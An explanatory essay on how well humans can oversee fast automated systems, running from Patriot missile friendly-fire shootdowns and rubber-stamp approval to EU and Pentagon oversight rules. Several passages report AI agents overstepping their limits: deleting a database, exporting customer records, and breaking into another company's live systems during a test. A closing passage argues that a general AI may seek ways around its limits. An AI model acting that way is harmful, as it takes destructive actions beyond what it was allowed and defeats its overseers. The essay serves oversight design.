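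People can have enough time to respond and still make a bad decision. In July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over southern Germany. One crew received an automated instruction to climb and the other to descend, but both descended and the aircraft collided. The crew that should have climbed had followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. A system that carried out the manoeuvres itself might have prevented the collision, but it would also have carried out any incorrect instructions.

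### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot air-defence system, which the US Army used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, can work at level 5 or level 6. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything it detected would have been hostile. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where there were also friendly aircraft. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s and warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992.

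On 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile aimed at its radar. Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, according to Breaking Defense. A press report in the AI Incident Database put the Tornado about 16 miles, or one minute's flying time, from the battery. The jet's electronic identification system had failed, and so had the cockpit light that should have warned the crew.

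Even if the battery's operators had most of that minute to veto the launch, they did not know the aircraft was friendly. If they had known, they could have stopped the launch in seconds. But the signal that should have identified the aircraft was missing, and the Army had taught them to trust the system. According to a military briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

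After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the system was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile homed in on a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

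The extra human step failed because preparing to fire and approving the shot had become the same action. The director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. Operators could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley thinks the recommendation was unfair hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they were shooting at an F-18.

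The Air Force then required its own approval for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. This rule would have prevented both shootdowns if the approver had had better information, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request approval. When approval takes longer than the missile's flight, requiring it protects friendly aircraft but prevents crews from defending against the missile. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

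Friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the invasion, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, but 11 engagements are too few to reliably estimate the system's general error rate. In at least one other dangerous encounter, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the system had targeted the jet, FlightGlobal reports.

A Pentagon advisory panel concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reports. The second shootdown suggests that a larger role helps only if operators know exactly what each of their actions will do. The Army has since added checks and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

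### When approval becomes a formality

Critics of human oversight argue that a person who approves hundreds of decisions under time pressure soon approves them without thinking. Hawley found that military developers thought little more than "a warm body" at the controls satisfied a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined.

The arithmetic supports the critics. Suppose an AI agent makes 600 requests a day and a careful check takes 2 minutes. Checking them all would take 20 hours, but a reviewer working eight hours without breaks has only 48 seconds for each. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy score won't show that the reviewer has stopped checking. A company could detect this by adding test requests that a careful reviewer should reject but that would do no harm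 if approved.

Studies also suggest a reviewer can make a system more acceptable without making it safer. Chiodo and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human involvement increased people's use of automated advice but reduced its accuracy. They also cite Ben Green's argument that rules requiring human oversight generally fail to fix flawed government algorithms but make them look legitimate. When something goes wrong, the reviewer may take the blame for a decision they had little chance to change.

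Evidence from AI agents is more mixed. Anthropic found that experienced users of its agents let them act without approval more often, but also interrupted them more often. They seem to have moved from approving actions to watching the agent. That may be a sensible use of their attention when an agent works slowly or its actions are easy to undo. Watching wouldn't have helped PocketOS, where one command deleted the database.

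Defenders of approval reply that people can require it only for irreversible actions. If only 30 of the 600 daily requests are irreversible, careful checks take one hour a day instead of 20. This answers most of the objection about volume, because the reviewer can read each of those requests properly and the agent can do everything else without waiting.

But someone has to know in advance which actions are irreversible. Crane didn't know that PocketOS's access token could delete data, and the request that exported 45,000 customer records from a financial firm looked like routine administration. A sequence of reversible actions can also add up to irreversible harm. Each of Knight Capital's trades was small, and a reviewer would have had no reason to refuse the first.

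Requiring human approval before an irreversible action helps least when waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A Patriot crew can't undo a launch or the impact of a missile they failed to intercept. If they had an hour to decide, they could investigate. When they have only seconds and aren't sure, an approval step only changes whether they risk firing at the wrong target or letting a real missile through. For such systems, people have to decide beforehand where the system may fire and what evidence it needs.

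### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed current legal rule on human oversight. It requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to notice malfunctions, override a result, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers safety components in electricity supply, but not trading programs or ordinary coding agents.

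Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has delayed these duties until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Companies that make these systems must build in oversight measures or specify them for the companies that use them. Users must assign competent people and suspend a system that poses certain risks, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that users have no clear duty to put the specified measures in place.

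Article 14 sets no time limit for stopping a system. A stop button that takes a minute to work would fit its wording even if the system can do serious harm in a second, though a regulator could argue that such oversight isn't effective.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its 2023 version doesn't require a person to approve each shot. It defines a supervised autonomous weapon as one that operators can stop before it does unacceptable damage. This amounts to requiring a positive time margin, but the directive gives no figure for the margin and no method for measuring it. The directive also requires weapons to finish an engagement within a period that fits the commander's intentions, but it sets no time limit for the operator's response.

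The directive exempts some supervised weapons from a special senior review, including those that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Operators of these weapons have the least time to intervene. The exemption makes sense if the limits on where the weapons can fire and what they can fire at are reliable, since supervision during the attack will add little.

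The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a voluntary statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, with a companion report on managing AI agents. The companion report says people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using controls the agent can't tamper with. It also says people can't approve every action, and recommends focusing approval on those that are risky, sensitive or irreversible. It lets organisations choose when to intervene and sets no maximum response time.

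None of these documents calls for measuring response latency and comparing it with time to harm. A single time limit for all systems would make little sense, since a 30-second limit would be too long to prevent a nine-second deletion and needlessly strict for a shoe order. But a rule could require the comparison for each serious kind of harm. American nuclear regulators already require it for some operator actions during a fire, and Raftari's test would require it for AI agents.

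### Does narrowness make a system supervisable?

In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that companies should not build AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants them to build tools that lack at least one of the three and so remain under human control. One such tool is a narrow system, which does one kind of task.

A narrow system is easier for people to oversee at several of the four points. Engineers can list most of what it can do, test it against known failures, and cap the few quantities it controls. If a program only trades shares, for example, nobody has to prepare for it to delete the company's e-mail. An operator who knows the task may also diagnose a fault faster.

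Time to harm depends on how fast a system acts, how much it controls and how tightly it is coupled to other things. Even narrow systems can act far faster than people, as Knight Capital's order program did and load-shedding relays do. The order program did only one job, and a relay is narrower still. But a very general AI that only writes advice may leave people days to respond.

This is only a partial objection to Aguirre, who mainly worries about people losing control of AI that can replace them. He treats autonomy as a separate danger, and a trading program that acts by itself is highly autonomous. His proposals would still regulate narrow systems according to their risk. The objection applies to anyone who concludes that a system is safe to supervise just because it is narrow.

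A fast system is also harder to control if it is general, because it may look for ways around its limits. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into another company's live systems while carrying out a security test. A grid relay can't look for a way around its settings, so engineers can usually rely on a limit they have tested. People can focus on setting limits in advance when a fast system is narrow. If it is general, they also have to show that the system can't get around those limits, and they won't have time to step in if they are wrong.
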